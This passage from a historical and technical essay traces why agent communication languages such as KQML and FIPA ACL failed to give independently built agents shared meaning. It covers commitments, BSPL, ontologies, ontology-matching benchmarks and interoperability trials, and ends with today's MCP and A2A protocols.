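The approach handles the two awkward messages from the earlier negotiation better than FIPA's definitions do. A seller that ends with "Okay, so the price is $5" can repeat what the buyer already knows without breaking a rule, because the rules don't depend on the buyer's beliefs, and the remark puts the seller on record. A seller that bluffs with "I cannot go below $8" becomes answerable for the claim. The buyer has evidence against the seller if it sells the same goods for $6 an hour later, but the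 bluff stays hidden if it never sells them for less than $8.

### A sale from offer to delivery

Later work on commitments generally uses a conditional form, `C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)`, in which the debtor is committed to bringing about the consequent if the antecedent comes true. This notation makes the terms of the bargain explicit but leaves the group implicit.

Consider an invented sale of a pump. On 1 March a seller's agent offers to deliver the pump within five days of payment, provided that the buyer pays 500 by 8 March. The offer creates this commitment:

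```
C(seller, buyer, buyer pays 500 by 8 March,
                 seller delivers pump within 5 days of payment)
```

At this point the seller does not have to deliver anything. The buyer does not owe anything either, because only the debtor is bound and the buyer has merely received an offer. The commitment can then develop in several ways:

| What happens next | State of the commitment |
|---|---|
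| The buyer has not paid by the end of 8 March | Expired, and nobody is at fault |
| The buyer pays on 4 March | Detached: the seller now owes delivery by 9 March unconditionally |
| The buyer has paid, and the pump arrives on 7 March | Satisfied |
| The buyer has paid, and no pump has arrived by the end of 9 March | Violated |
| The buyer tells the seller not to bother | Released |

The parties can also transfer a commitment. The seller may delegate delivery to a warehouse, or the buyer may assign the benefit to a customer, who then becomes the creditor. If the seller cancels after the buyer has paid, the marketplace's rules determine what follows. Singh calls such rules metacommitments, since they are commitments about commitments. For example, one might replace the broken commitment with a new one to refund the buyer within two days.

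An auditor with a log of these events can work out the state of the sale on any date without seeing either agent's code. A signed copy of the offer proves that the seller made a commitment, because sending the offer creates the commitment. But a message from the buyer that reads "I have paid" proves only that the buyer sent it. To confirm payment, the auditor needs a bank record that both parties have agreed to accept. To confirm delivery, the auditor needs a receipt from someone whose word both parties accept. With those records, the log can prove whether the seller kept its promise, but not whether the seller meant to keep it.

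Commitments also make protocols more flexible, because agents can establish who owes what to whom through different sequences of messages. Developers usually specified an interaction protocol as a diagram of states and the messages that lead from one to the next. Singh objected that such a diagram only puts tokens in order, and would work just as well if `request` and `promise` were replaced with arbitrary words. He reworked a well-known protocol by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which agent A makes a request, B promises to fulfil it, B reports that the work is done, and A declares itself satisfied. If B already has a standing commitment to honour A's requests, the agents can skip the promise. If B promises without having been asked, they can start at that step.

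### When two logs disagree

The auditor in the pump sale had a single log, but in practice each agent keeps its own, and messages take time to arrive. If the seller withdraws the offer on the morning of 4 March while the buyer's payment is on its way, the withdrawal comes before the payment in the seller's log and after it in the buyer's. Both logs are accurate, yet the buyer concludes that the seller owes a pump, while the seller concludes that it owes at most a refund.

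Later languages by Singh, Amit Chopra and colleagues deal with this by specifying the information that agents exchange. The best known is BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language, which Singh introduced in 2011. A BSPL protocol lists messages and their parameters but gives no order for them. In simplified notation, a protocol for the sale could look like this:

```
Buyer  -> Seller:  ask     [out id, out item]
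Seller -> Buyer:   quote   [in id, in item, out price]
Buyer  -> Seller:  accept  [in id, in item, in price, out outcome]
Buyer  -> Seller:  decline [in id, in item, in price, out outcome]
```

The word `in` means the sender must already have a value for the parameter from messages it has sent or received. The word `out` means the sender must not have a value yet and supplies one by sending the message. The `id` is a key that identifies one sale, and within that sale every other parameter can have only one value.

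The order of events follows from these rules. The seller cannot send a quote before receiving the buyer's question, because it would have no `id` or `item` to put in the quote. The buyer cannot both accept and decline, because both messages would supply a value for `outcome`, which can have only one. An agent can apply the rules using only its own record of messages, even if the network delivers them out of order.

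To allow withdrawals, a designer might add a message from seller to buyer that also supplies `outcome`. Then both agents could supply a value at the same time, which is what went wrong on 4 March. Software can detect this conflict in the protocol before anyone builds an agent. The designer could remove the conflict by letting only the buyer settle the outcome. The seller would then have to ask to withdraw and wait for the buyer's answer.

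An observer can check much of what agents do under a protocol of this kind. If the seller quotes for a different `item` from the one the buyer asked about under the same `id`, the observer can see the error in the messages without having to work out what the seller believes. Commitments can be based on the same information, since an acceptance and its price determine what each side owes.

Both approaches still take the meaning of the terms as given, so two parties can agree on the wording of a commitment and disagree about whether it has been met. In the pump sale, the buyer may take "deliver" to mean that the pump reaches the factory, while the seller's software records a delivery when the courier collects it. If the courier collects the pump on 8 March and arrives on 11 March, the commitment is satisfied on the seller's reading and violated on the buyer's. The figure of 500 may or may not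 include tax, and BSPL carries it unchanged from message to message either way.

An authority within the group can rule on such disputes, but only after the pump is late, and it needs a definition of delivery to do so. Singh compared his groups to an electronic auction market designed by Juan Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, but noted that, unlike his groups, the market also fixed the meanings of the terms its traders used.

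## Why did naming a shared ontology not give agents a shared vocabulary?

Both ACLs left the meaning of terms such as "deliver" to an ontology, which the sender of a message could name in the `:ontology` field. Poslad prints a FIPA message in which a customer's agent asks a hotelier's agent to book a suite from 23 June to 23 September. The message's `:ontology` field contains only the word `Hotel`. The hotelier's agent cannot work out from that word where to find the ontology or which version the customer means. It also cannot assume a notation, because FIPA never chose one for ontologies.

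An ontology's name might not refer to anything published. In its specification of an ontology service, FIPA (2000) based its model of communication on the assumption that two agents share an ontology for their subject, and claimed that this makes them give the same meaning to the symbols in a message. But FIPA also let designers build an ontology into an agent's code without publishing it, so two programmers could write different ontologies and call them both `Hotel`. An agent could reply with `not-understood` if it did not recognise an ontology's name, but it had no reason to object if it recognised the name and had different definitions for it.

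### What it means to commit to an ontology

Tom Gruber, who developed Ontolingua at Stanford, tried to define what agents agree to when they share an ontology. *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing* (Gruber, 1993) describes an ontology as giving each term a description for human readers and, where possible, formal axioms that limit how agents may use it. An agent commits to the ontology if its observable actions are consistent with these definitions. This is easier to check than FIPA's conditions on belief, because an inspector only has to look at what the agent does. Gruber called a shared commitment "a guarantee of consistency, but not completeness", because the agents do not need to know the same facts or answer every question that the vocabulary can express.

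Consistency is a weak requirement, partly because Gruber wanted it to be. One of his design rules was that an ontology should make as few claims about the world as the agents' task allows, so that different groups could adopt it and add what they needed. He illustrated this with an ontology for engineers, who write equations such as f = kx + c and leave the reader to guess which symbols are constants and what units they are in. His first draft defined a physical quantity as a number paired with one of seven standard units. The number had to be a "double-float", a computer format for storing numbers.

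Gruber criticised both restrictions because how a program stores a number has nothing to do with what a length is, and engineers use many more than seven units. In his revision, a quantity has a magnitude and a unit of measure, and all real numbers count as magnitudes. He left the definition open to other kinds of magnitude so that a later ontology could add vectors.

The looser definition suits more users but rules out fewer interpretations. Gruber saw no conflict here because, in his view, designers should define a distinction as tightly as they can once they decide it is worth making, but that advice only helps with distinctions they have noticed.

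Ontolingua was supposed to help people notice when they understood a definition differently. The Stanford group behind the language also ran a web server where people in different places could browse, write and edit ontologies. According to Labrou and colleagues, users could assemble a new ontology from a library of modules, add their own definitions, check the result for logical consistency and publish it back to the library. The server gave people a shared text to discuss, and its software could find contradictions in that text, but it could not detect when two groups had read a consistent definition differently.

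### Two hotels and one definition of price

Suppose that two hotels adopt the same published ontology, which contains these invented axioms:

```
1. Every room on offer has exactly one price per night.
2. A price is an amount of money greater than zero.
3. The price of a stay is the sum of the prices of its nights.
4. In any one hotel, a suite has a higher price than a double room.
```

Hotel A's programmer takes `price` to mean the room charge before the 10 per cent tax, while Hotel B's programmer takes it to mean what the guest pays with tax.

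| | Hotel A | Hotel B |
|---|---|---|
| Room charge for a double | 100 | 96 |
| Tax | 10 | 9.60 |
| `price` of a double | 100 | 105.60 |
| `price` of a suite | 150 | 165 |
| `price` of a double for three nights | 300 | 316.80 |
| What the guest pays for one night in a double | 110 | 105.60 |

Both hotels satisfy all four axioms. A traveller's assistant that asks each for the price of a double room will choose Hotel A, and the traveller will pay 4.40 more than at Hotel B. By Gruber's definition, both hotels have kept their commitment to the ontology, because their actions are consistent with it.

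Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, explains why this can happen with any ontology of this kind. In logic, a model of a set of axioms is an interpretation that makes all of them true. The people who write an ontology choose axioms that are true under the interpretations they have in mind, which Guarino calls the intended models, but the axioms usually have other models too. If the writers meant `price` to include tax, Hotel A's price list is one of these unintended models.

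The meaning of a term is also more than a list of its current values. Guarino represents it as a function that gives, for each possible state of the world w, the set of things the term applies to in that state. The two hotels use different functions:

```
price_A(w) = all pairs (room, amount) where amount is
             the room charge in w
price_B(w) = all pairs (room, amount) where amount is
             the room charge plus tax in w
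```

If the tax rate in w is zero, the two functions give the same pairs. A developer who tested both agents on a tax-exempt booking would find that they agreed. Guarino argues that even a complete list of the intended models only excludes some absurd interpretations and does not describe what the words mean.

The designers could add the terms `room-charge` and `tax` and an axiom that the price is their sum. This excludes Hotel A's reading, but now the programmers have to agree on `tax`. One may count a city's nightly charge per visitor as a tax, while the other treats it as a separate fee that the guest pays at the desk. The designers can define that too. According to Guarino, an ontology gets closer to its intended meaning as designers add axioms or describe more of the world, and in principle it could become perfect. But a detailed ontology is hard to develop and slow to reason with. He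 therefore distinguished detailed ontologies, which people consult occasionally to settle what a term means, from coarse ones, which running systems use and which are meant for users who already agree on what the terms mean.

Ontology designers could also write "includes tax" in the description for human readers. That would help a programmer who read it, but the agents of the 1990s could not read it.

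### FIPA's ontology agent

FIPA proposed a dedicated ontology agent that other agents could consult while they were running. It would find and maintain public ontologies, answer questions about their terms, translate between them, and help two agents find one they could both use. In one of FIPA's scenarios, a farmer's agent asks for pictures of diseased citrus. The picture agent has none under that name, so it asks the ontology agent for the kinds of citrus, gets back oranges and lemons, and sends pictures of those.

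To find common ground, an agent would begin by sending its request under its own ontology. If the receiver did not know that ontology, the agent could search a directory for another provider that did. It could also ask the ontology agent how its own ontology was related to the receiver's. FIPA defined six possible relationships:

| Relationship | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Extension | One fruit ontology adds the class "citrus" above "lemon" and "orange" and keeps everything else |
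| Identical | Two copies of one file |
| Equivalent | The same terms and axioms in different notations |
| Strongly translatable | Every class in an English fruit ontology has a counterpart in a French one |
| Weakly translatable | The French ontology has pears and grapefruit, but the English one does not, so translation loses them |
| Approximately translatable | Chinese cooking uses coriander leaves and files the plant under parsley, while European cooking uses the seeds and files it under pepper |

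Translation works well when the difference is explicit. In FIPA's example, the ontology agent converts 50 degrees Fahrenheit in an American ontology to 10 degrees Celsius in an Italian one, since each message includes the unit. Translation is harder to apply to the two hotels because their ontologies are identical. FIPA considered communication "guaranteed" between agents with identical ontologies because they share both the vocabulary and the axioms. An annex to the same specification, which reproduces much of Guarino's paper, undermines this claim by explaining that axioms can only approximate the intended meaning.

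FIPA did not require agent platforms to include an ontology agent, and an ontology agent could answer that it was unable to do a task. FIPA conceded that translating between ontologies and finding a shared one were "in general very difficult and not always possible". In August 2001, the ontology service specification was still listed as experimental, a stage below a standard (FIPA, 2001). A FIPA work plan of that year proposed to reopen the specification and bring it closer to work on the semantic web, an effort to publish data on the web in a form that programs can interpret. The plan also proposed designing a test in which platforms would try out each other's ontology services.

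Developers built parts of the proposal. Suguri, Kodama and colleagues demonstrated theirs in *Implementation of FIPA Ontology Service* with an online shop that combined several databases with different structures. But when Briola, Locoro and Mascardi surveyed the field in *Ontology Agents in FIPA-compliant Platforms*, they found no FIPA-compliant ontology agent that offered every service. One reason they gave was that FIPA had based its service on a model of knowledge called OKBC, while the semantic web community settled on a different language, OWL. The other was that looking up whether one class is a subclass of another is almost trivial, but determining whether terms from two ontologies mean the same thing is much harder. Jade, one of the most widely used FIPA platforms, was designed for programmers to turn an ontology into Java classes inside each agent, so agents built this way could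 not adopt a new ontology when they met an unfamiliar agent.

### What a matcher does

Researchers have studied that harder question separately, as ontology matching. A matcher takes two ontologies and, optionally, a partial result to start from, settings, and outside resources such as a dictionary. It returns a list of correspondences, called an alignment. Each correspondence contains a term from each ontology, the relation between them (such as "equivalent" or "more general"), and usually a confidence score between 0 and 1.

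Simple matchers compare the spelling of names, for instance by counting the short runs of letters they have in common. Others look up synonyms or compare the terms' positions in the two hierarchies. Evaluators then compare the alignment with a reference alignment that experts have prepared:

```
precision = correct correspondences found / all correspondences found
recall    = correct correspondences found / all correspondences in the reference
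F-measure = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Briola and colleagues built an ontology agent for Jade that did this, and published a sample of its output for two ontologies about academic life. The agent found 72 correspondences, of which 7 were correct, so its precision was 0.097. Its recall was 0.084, which implies that the reference alignment contained about 83 correspondences. Some of the correct matches were easy, such as `Book` with `Book`. An agent using this alignment to translate messages would have mistranslated about nine terms out of ten.

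Matchers have improved a great deal since then. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared them on common tests for two decades. Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues (2025) report in *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* that 20 systems took part that year, across 12 tracks. Some of the new entrants used LLMs. In the anatomy track, matchers had to align 2,744 classes of mouse anatomy with 3,304 of human anatomy. The conference track used seven ontologies about organising academic conferences and tested every pair, for 21 tasks in total.

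| Matcher | Anatomy: precision | Recall | F-measure | Conference: precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcha | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.941 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Agent-OM (uses an LLM) | 0.959 | 0.883 | 0.920 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| ALIN | 0.942 | 0.884 | 0.912 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| LogMapLLM (uses an LLM) | 0.964 | 0.842 | 0.899 | did not enter | | |
| LogMap | 0.917 | 0.848 | 0.881 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
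| Baseline that matches identical names only | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.766 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

The best matchers can save an expert most of the work of aligning the anatomy ontologies. ALIN achieved the best F-measure on the conference ontologies, 0.65, but more than a third of the correspondences it found were wrong. A program using the alignments would often have no warning of these errors, because five of the seven matchers in the conference track gave every correspondence a confidence of 1.0.

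Some terms have no single counterpart in another ontology. For example, one conference ontology has a class for accepted papers, while another has only papers and decisions, so the equivalent of "accepted paper" is "paper with a decision that is an acceptance". A separate track tests these complex correspondences. Only Matcha entered the track's conference task, and none of the complex correspondences it produced were correct.

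*Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025) describes Agent-OM's first entry in the OAEI, with one version using commercial LLMs and a cheaper one using open-source models. Its results varied widely. In a test with archaeological vocabularies in four languages, it had the best average F-measure, though only 0.33, and was the first system to find any correspondences between the French and Italian terms. An LLM has an obvious advantage there, since words with the same meaning in different languages may have few letters in common. But Agent-OM scored 0.211 when matching tumour terms in SNOMED, a clinical terminology, with those in the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus. LogMapLLM, a version of the older matcher LogMap, led that test with 0.782. How a developer combines an LLM with other methods evidently matters as much as having one.

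Newer models will probably do better than those of 2025, but part of the difficulty lies in the reference alignments used to score them. The conference track also has a version of its reference alignment in which each correspondence is rated by the share of people who agreed with it. Some correspondences that the experts had accepted fell from 1.0 to nearly 0 in that version (OAEI, 2025), so no matcher can be right about those terms for everyone who uses them.

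Software can detect some mistakes by merging the two ontologies under the proposed alignment and looking for contradictions. Under alignments from five of the seven matchers, one conference ontology's class of rejected papers could not have any members, which is clearly wrong. On the anatomy track, OAEI (2025) found that only four of the eleven alignments were free of such problems, all from versions of LogMap. This check would not help the traveller, because a matcher would pair `price` with `price` in the two hotels' ontologies, and merging two identical sets of axioms creates no new contradiction.

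### Who writes the ontology and keeps it up to date?

FIPA's guidelines for building an ontology list more than a dozen activities, including interviewing experts, formalising what they know, evaluating the result, documenting it, and recording every release. In their sample plan for an ontology of chemicals, a trade association works out the concepts and a software company writes the code. The subject is well settled, with 103 elements whose properties can be taken from a standard handbook. Even so, the guidelines warn that nobody can test such a plan for completeness, because someone may find a missing term at any time.

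This work mostly benefits people other than those who pay for it. A hotel that already takes bookings through its own software gains little from formalising `price` unless its customers' agents use the same definition. If it does formalise the term, it must then update its software as the ontology changes.

Guarino recommended that large communities agree on one top-level ontology for general concepts such as time, object and event, and derive their specialised ontologies from it. FIPA adopted the recommendation but admitted that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory top-level ontology. By the time of Briola and colleagues' survey there were at least seven, ranging from 30 classes to 300,000, so a community that wanted a common foundation first had to choose among them.

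Matching moves some of the work from writing ontologies to checking alignments. One OAEI track measures this with a simulated expert who answers a matcher's questions. On the conference ontologies, ALIN's F-measure rose from 0.665 without the expert to 0.79 after 187 rounds of questions, when the expert was always right. When the expert gave a wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, the F-measure was 0.574, lower than without the expert.

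### Where shared vocabularies work

Shared vocabularies can still work in some fields. FIPA's annex makes an exception for specialised technical terms whose meaning a community of people has already agreed on, and the anatomy results support it. The two anatomy ontologies come from separate medical and biological projects, yet classes with the same name almost always referred to the same body part, and the baseline that matches only identical names had a precision of 0.997. On the conference ontologies, which use ordinary words such as "session" and "speaker", the same method had a precision of 0.76. Anatomists had agreed on names for body parts long before anyone wrote an ontology, so ontology developers only had to record them.

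Still, an anatomical name is easier to agree on than a commercial term, and the test compares classes, not messages. A booking site can get closer to that kind of agreement by defining `price` as the total the guest pays, checking a sample of bills, and removing hotels that break the rule. This creates a shared vocabulary for one purpose because a single body wrote the definition and enforces it, but the ACLs were meant for agents that had no such body in common.

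Standards for product data show how far this kind of agreement extends. Manufacturers and buyers use several large classification schemes, each with its own organisation to maintain it. For a new track in 2025, the OAEI compiled reference alignments between them, which include these counts:

| Pair of standards | Equivalent classes | Classes that only overlap |
|---|---|---|
| ETIM and eClass | 2,371 | 291 |
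| GPC and UNSPSC | 255 | 17,738 |
| eClass and UNSPSC | 329 | 55,573 |

ETIM and eClass both describe products by detailed technical properties, and the reference lists 2,371 equivalences for the 2,877 ETIM classes in the test. UNSPSC is mainly a hierarchy of purchasing categories, with only three properties in the test data. When two classes only overlap, some products belong to both and others to just one, so a buyer's agent that knows only an item's UNSPSC class often cannot tell its eClass class, even if both companies follow their own standard exactly.

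## What happened when the languages were put to use?

Most KQML agents never managed to exchange messages with agents from other developers, so disputes about beliefs and vocabularies did not yet matter for them. In 1999, after eight years of experiments with the language, Labrou and colleagues reported that different KQML implementations could not, in general, interoperate. They had helped develop KQML, so they had no reason to exaggerate its problems.

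### KQML and its dialects

Several groups built systems on KQML in the 1990s. InfoSleuth, from the American research consortium MCC, combined information from different sources and had separate agents for finding services, checking identities and looking up ontologies. Boeing's KAoS was a framework for agents that hold long conversations under set policies. JATLite, from Stanford, let programmers quickly create agents that ran in a web browser, and a single router delivered all their messages.

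Each system used its own variant of KQML and its own services for naming agents, registering them and finding help. An agent written for JATLite registered with JATLite's router and had no standard way to join InfoSleuth. Labrou and colleagues complained that nobody ran a service where an agent could register just by sending a registration message. Infomaster, another Stanford system, moved further from the original design by always using KIF for content and dropping the separation between a message and its content.

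Many of these differences were small enough for programmers to remove. Labrou and colleagues thought the main reason programmers had not done so was "a lack of a real motivation", since a research group gained nothing by making its agents work with another group's. The lack of an official specification probably discouraged some large projects, but it also left researchers free to experiment.

In 1998 Singh gave two reasons why agents from different developers misread each other. The receiver may not know the terms of the sender's application, and, perhaps more important in his view, developers understood even the basic acts differently. He wrote that KQML agents were notorious for replacing all other acts with variants of `tell`. Suppose an agent called joe asks for a share price by sending a `tell` with the content "joe needs the price of IBM". An agent whose programmer uses `tell` the same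 way replies with the price, but another only stores the fact that joe needs it.

If a group of developers shares such a habit, they have a dialect, which an outsider could learn. Singh called a variant used by only one agent an "idiolect". He argued that definitions based on private beliefs and intentions produce idiolects, because each agent can decide for itself what a message means. FIPA's definitions were also of this kind, so he did not expect their formal logic to help. He welcomed dialects with public rules. A marketplace could publish its rules, and designers would know in advance how far agents from elsewhere could follow them.

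### Connecting FIPA's platforms

Some of FIPA's member companies wanted to test its official specification. In *Results of Durham*, Chiariglione (1998) announced that eight members had agreed to join a first trial in Seoul. Four companies took part in January 1999: Broadcom, Comtec, CSELT and Siemens. Each brought an agent platform, the software that runs agents and delivers their messages, and they connected the platforms over a local network. The platforms ran on different hardware and operating systems and were written in different programming languages.

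The companies tested basic agent management and a simple appointment-scheduling application, and most of the tests succeeded. Aparicio, Chiariglione and colleagues, in *FIPA*, found it "amazing" that the platforms connected so smoothly the first time. They were leading members of FIPA and had an interest in a good result, but later tests also went fairly well. Poslad reports that trials at FIPA meetings in 1999 and 2001 connected three open-source platforms: JADE from CSELT, FIPA-OS from Nortel, and ZEUS. The developers needed to make only minor changes before the core functions worked together.

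Even so, a small error could stop all communication. In *Evaluation of FIPA-OS 1.03*, Laukkanen (2000) checked that platform against 28 requirements he had collected from FIPA's specifications. It met 27 of them but could not exchange messages with JADE, because its developers had wrapped an interface definition in an extra module not in the standard. Earlier versions had worked with JADE. Such an error is at least easy to notice, since no messages get through.

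Laukkanen's list shows what "FIPA-compliant" meant to someone choosing a platform. His requirements covered addresses, directories, message delivery and syntax, but not whether an agent that sends an `inform` believes its content.

FIPA also left developers many choices. Aparicio and colleagues warned that agents could not talk to each other if each developer implemented an arbitrary part of the specifications or added extensions. Agents could look up each other's services in a directory, but Suguri and colleagues noted that it did not record which communicative acts an agent understood. FIPA later offered several options at different layers of communication, and Helin and Campadello's *Providing Messaging Interoperability in FIPA Communication Architecture* describes gateways that translate between incompatible ones. A gateway can make a message readable even if the sender and receiver don't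 agree on what it means.

### FACTS and MARINER

FACTS was one of two projects that tried the standards in larger applications. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, it aimed to show that independently built agent systems could work together by following the standards. It ran from 1998 to 2000, and its applications included a travel market and a service for audio-visual entertainment.

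Poslad summarises what the developers learned. The travel team found that FIPA's model reduced the work of getting applications to interoperate, and that the communicative acts were intuitive and covered most cases. The team's main technical problem was using products from different vendors with IIOP, the protocol FIPA chose to carry messages between platforms. The entertainment team reported that ordinary application developers found beliefs and intentions complex to build and often could not tell intentions from desires in their programs.

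These two reports are compatible, because a programmer can find `request` intuitive from its name and a short English description without knowing how to implement its formal definition.

The MARINER project used FIPA agents to control load in telecommunications networks. Jeremy Pitt and Abe Mamdani, who reported on it in 1999, could not tell whether FIPA meant its semantics as guidance for developers or as conditions that agents had to satisfy. They also argued that the meaning of an act varies with its context, which makes acts hard to standardise one at a time. They wanted FIPA to concentrate on interaction protocols, because a protocol supplies some of that context.

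### Agentcities

The most ambitious test was Agentcities, a worldwide network of permanently running FIPA platforms. The EU funded its central project from 2001 to 2003. Each platform was to offer one real city's services, such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, for other agents to find and combine. CORDIS lists "true interoperability at the semantic level" among the project's milestones. According to Poslad, close to 150 systems were connected.

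The project first had to get the platforms to exchange messages reliably. Its partners put a test suite on the web, and developers improved their platforms until the platforms worked together smoothly. CORDIS's *Testbed for Worldwide Agent Network* adds that several other developers made their platforms FIPA-compliant to join.

Progress on meaning was slower. Willmott, Dale and Charlton, in *Agent Communication Semantics for Open Environments*, took stock in 2002, when 40 platforms had registered and about 30 were running regularly. They set out four milestones for the use of formal semantics:

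1. People can work out precisely, offline, what any message means in its context.
2. Agents use the definitions to generate messages.
3. Agents use them to interpret incoming messages in a limited domain.
4. Agents do both across many domains.

Willmott and colleagues judged that researchers had not fully reached even the first milestone, except in isolated demonstrations with very limited domains. Many agents generated messages, but often with code that programmers had written specifically for that task, so their meaning remained implicit in the code. The network's developers had chosen notations for protocols, acts, content and ontologies, but had not yet combined them into one framework.

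By the end of the project, the partners had written ontologies for hotels, restaurants, cinemas, banking and several other domains, as well as general ones for matters such as time and addresses. They also combined services from different providers into working applications on the live network. CORDIS describes the network's own services, such as its directories, as well-tested prototypes. The results at the four levels of understanding were uneven:

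| What agents had to share | What happened in Agentcities |
|---|---|
| Syntax | Messages got through once developers had tested and corrected their platforms |
| The communicative act | Developers used FIPA's acts within agreed protocols, although an act's meaning in a protocol often differed from its separate definition |
| What the terms refer to | Agents relied on ontologies that the project had written and published for its own domains |
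| What follows in context | The network prescribed no formalism for context, because Willmott and colleagues assumed no common worldwide one |

The evidence is strongest for syntax, because the test suite checked the platforms directly. For acts and terms, the evidence is mainly demonstrations that worked. CORDIS's summary gives no count of misreadings, and a demonstration can succeed even if its developers would disagree about cases it didn't include.

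### Protocols instead of beliefs

According to Poslad, most application developers did not implement FIPA's semantics. They gave each message an informal meaning based on its place in a conversation. In FIPA's protocol for requests, the receiver first agrees or refuses, and if it agrees, it later reports either the result or a failure. The programmer of a traveller's assistant decides in advance what the program should do at each step. When an `agree` arrives after a request to book a room, the assistant waits for the result without having to infer anything about the hotel's intentions.

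Toolkits such as JADE made this approach easy. They parsed messages and tracked conversations, so the programmer only had to write the application. Labrou and colleagues had already noticed the same trend among KQML systems in 1999. They thought a scripted conversation would be useful to designers because other agents can observe it, but did not regard it as a test of conformance.

But the protocols did not always fit FIPA's definitions. Poslad gives the example of `cancel`, which FIPA defined for stopping a single act that takes time. If joe subscribes to the price of IBM stock, the subscription may last for months, but each message in it is complete as soon as it is sent. Joe wants to end the whole conversation, but the definition covers only individual acts. A sensible programmer would treat `cancel` as ending the subscription anyway. Another might reject it, because Poslad lists FIPA's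 subscription protocol as one that cannot be cancelled.

Some developers did try to implement the semantics. In 2004, Louis and Martinez reported an add-on for JADE that processed messages using beliefs written in SL. As Poslad describes it, a loop turned each incoming message into a semantic representation, a statement that the agent could reason about. Interpretation principles then produced new statements from these, and other operations read and updated the agent's beliefs.

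Suppose stock-server informs joe that IBM is trading at 14. Joe might use one principle to infer that stock-server wants him to believe this, and another to add the price to his beliefs if he trusts the server. A programmer could then change whom joe trusts without rewriting the code for every kind of message.

Louis and Martinez considered three ways to do the reasoning. They could use an existing inference engine for this kind of logic, but these were usually not publicly available. They could use a general-purpose rule engine, but would have to translate FIPA's logic into its rules. Or they could write a special engine. Their framework transferred beliefs from one agent to another but not intentions, although they claimed that intentions would be easy to add. An agent could learn a price from an `inform` but could not adopt the goal in a `request` in the same way, so a hotel's programmer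 would still have had to write the code that turns a request into a booking.

### Why the languages declined

Researchers paid most attention to the semantics, which nobody could verify. In the projects, developers found the definitions hard to use and mostly ignored them, which gives some support to the view that unverifiable semantics held the languages back. But developers still connected platforms and built applications. Poslad observes that developers and users cared less about formal verification than about whether a system performed as expected, and that most business standards of the time defined only syntax. Unverifiable semantics is therefore a better explanation for FIPA's inability to guarantee shared meaning than for the small number of companies that adopted the language.

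The cost of ontologies probably mattered more for open applications. *Modeling Utility Ontologies in Agentcities* notes that large ontology projects typically involved only academics with AI backgrounds. The Agentcities partners had a grant for this work, but a hotel had little reason to pay for it. But this cost cannot explain much of what happened to KQML, whose implementations already differed in how they named and registered agents.

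Labrou and colleagues' explanation, the lack of an incentive, fits KQML best, because research groups left even minor incompatibilities in place for years. Agentcities also supports it, because developers corrected their platforms once there was a network to join, and some added FIPA support for the first time. But the incentive depended heavily on research funding. Comtec, one of the companies in the Seoul trial, offered a public platform from February 1999 where others could test their agents over the internet. Suguri and colleagues record that this service stopped during the upheaval of a management buyout.

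Another explanation is that agent researchers worked too separately from the web. In 1999, Labrou and colleagues wrote that no major company had shown interest in ACLs and that no internet standards body had them on its agenda. FIPA's original choice of IIOP added to the problem, because the protocol suited private networks without firewalls. FIPA later allowed messages to be sent over HTTP and to use XML, as most other standards did. Yet in 2007 Poslad still thought that widespread deployment of multi-agent systems was some time off, so the web formats had not been enough. By then, the organisations behind web standards were working on similar problems with greater resources.

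There were also few open applications with agents from several vendors. Poslad writes that most types of agent system had a single developer. A company that writes all its own agents gains little from a standard meaning, because it can correct a misreading by changing its code. It is less clear whether the shortage of open systems held the languages back or resulted from their faults, since companies might have built more open systems if the languages had worked better. There was some demand for communication between companies, which were already using other standards to exchange documents and run transactions. But they could meet much of that demand by agreeing in advance on the format and purpose of each document.

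The lack of incentives and open applications probably explains most of the low adoption, and each problem made the other worse. A company had little reason to support a standard that few others used for real transactions, and a market for independently built agents could not develop until many companies supported a common standard.

Whether the languages failed depends on what one expected of them. Labrou and colleagues denied that KQML was a failure, arguing that it had shown what an ACL is and which problems ACL designers have to solve. In a 2003 internet survey, Poslad identified 80 projects that reported using FIPA's specifications. JADE was still under active development in 2007, and five telecommunications companies had formed a board to promote it for mobile applications. In 2005, FIPA became a standards activity of the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, and one of FIPA's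 later working groups tried to connect agents with web services.

The languages did not achieve what their designers had promised, which was that agents built by strangers would understand each other because they used the same language and named the same ontology. The Agentcities partners came closest, but they had written the ontologies for their own network, and their developers had used the same tests to correct the platforms.

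## What do today's agent protocols define, and what do they leave to the model?

Few companies in the 1990s needed their agents to work with other companies' agents, but many now do. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), engineers in supply chains and financial services found that agents built on different frameworks could not hand work to each other without custom code for each pair, and each new vendor required more of it. The foundation has an interest in promoting its protocols, but their rapid adoption suggests that the need is real.

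Three protocols show the range of current designs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), originally from the AI company Anthropic, connects an LLM agent to tools (programs that fetch data or carry out actions for it). Agent2Agent (A2A), originally from Google, lets one agent delegate work to another. The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), from the standards body Ecma International, defines an envelope for messages in ordinary language.

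| Protocol | Current version | Governing body |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | 2026-07-28 | Agentic AI Foundation |
| A2A | 1.0, from March 2026 | Agentic AI Foundation, since August 2026 |
| NLIP | First edition, December 2025 | Ecma International |

The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits when it released the July version. The project now plans to release two versions a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026).

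Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June, and IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into it in August (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). A year later, A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. More than 150 organisations support A2A, and Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant with agents inside apps.

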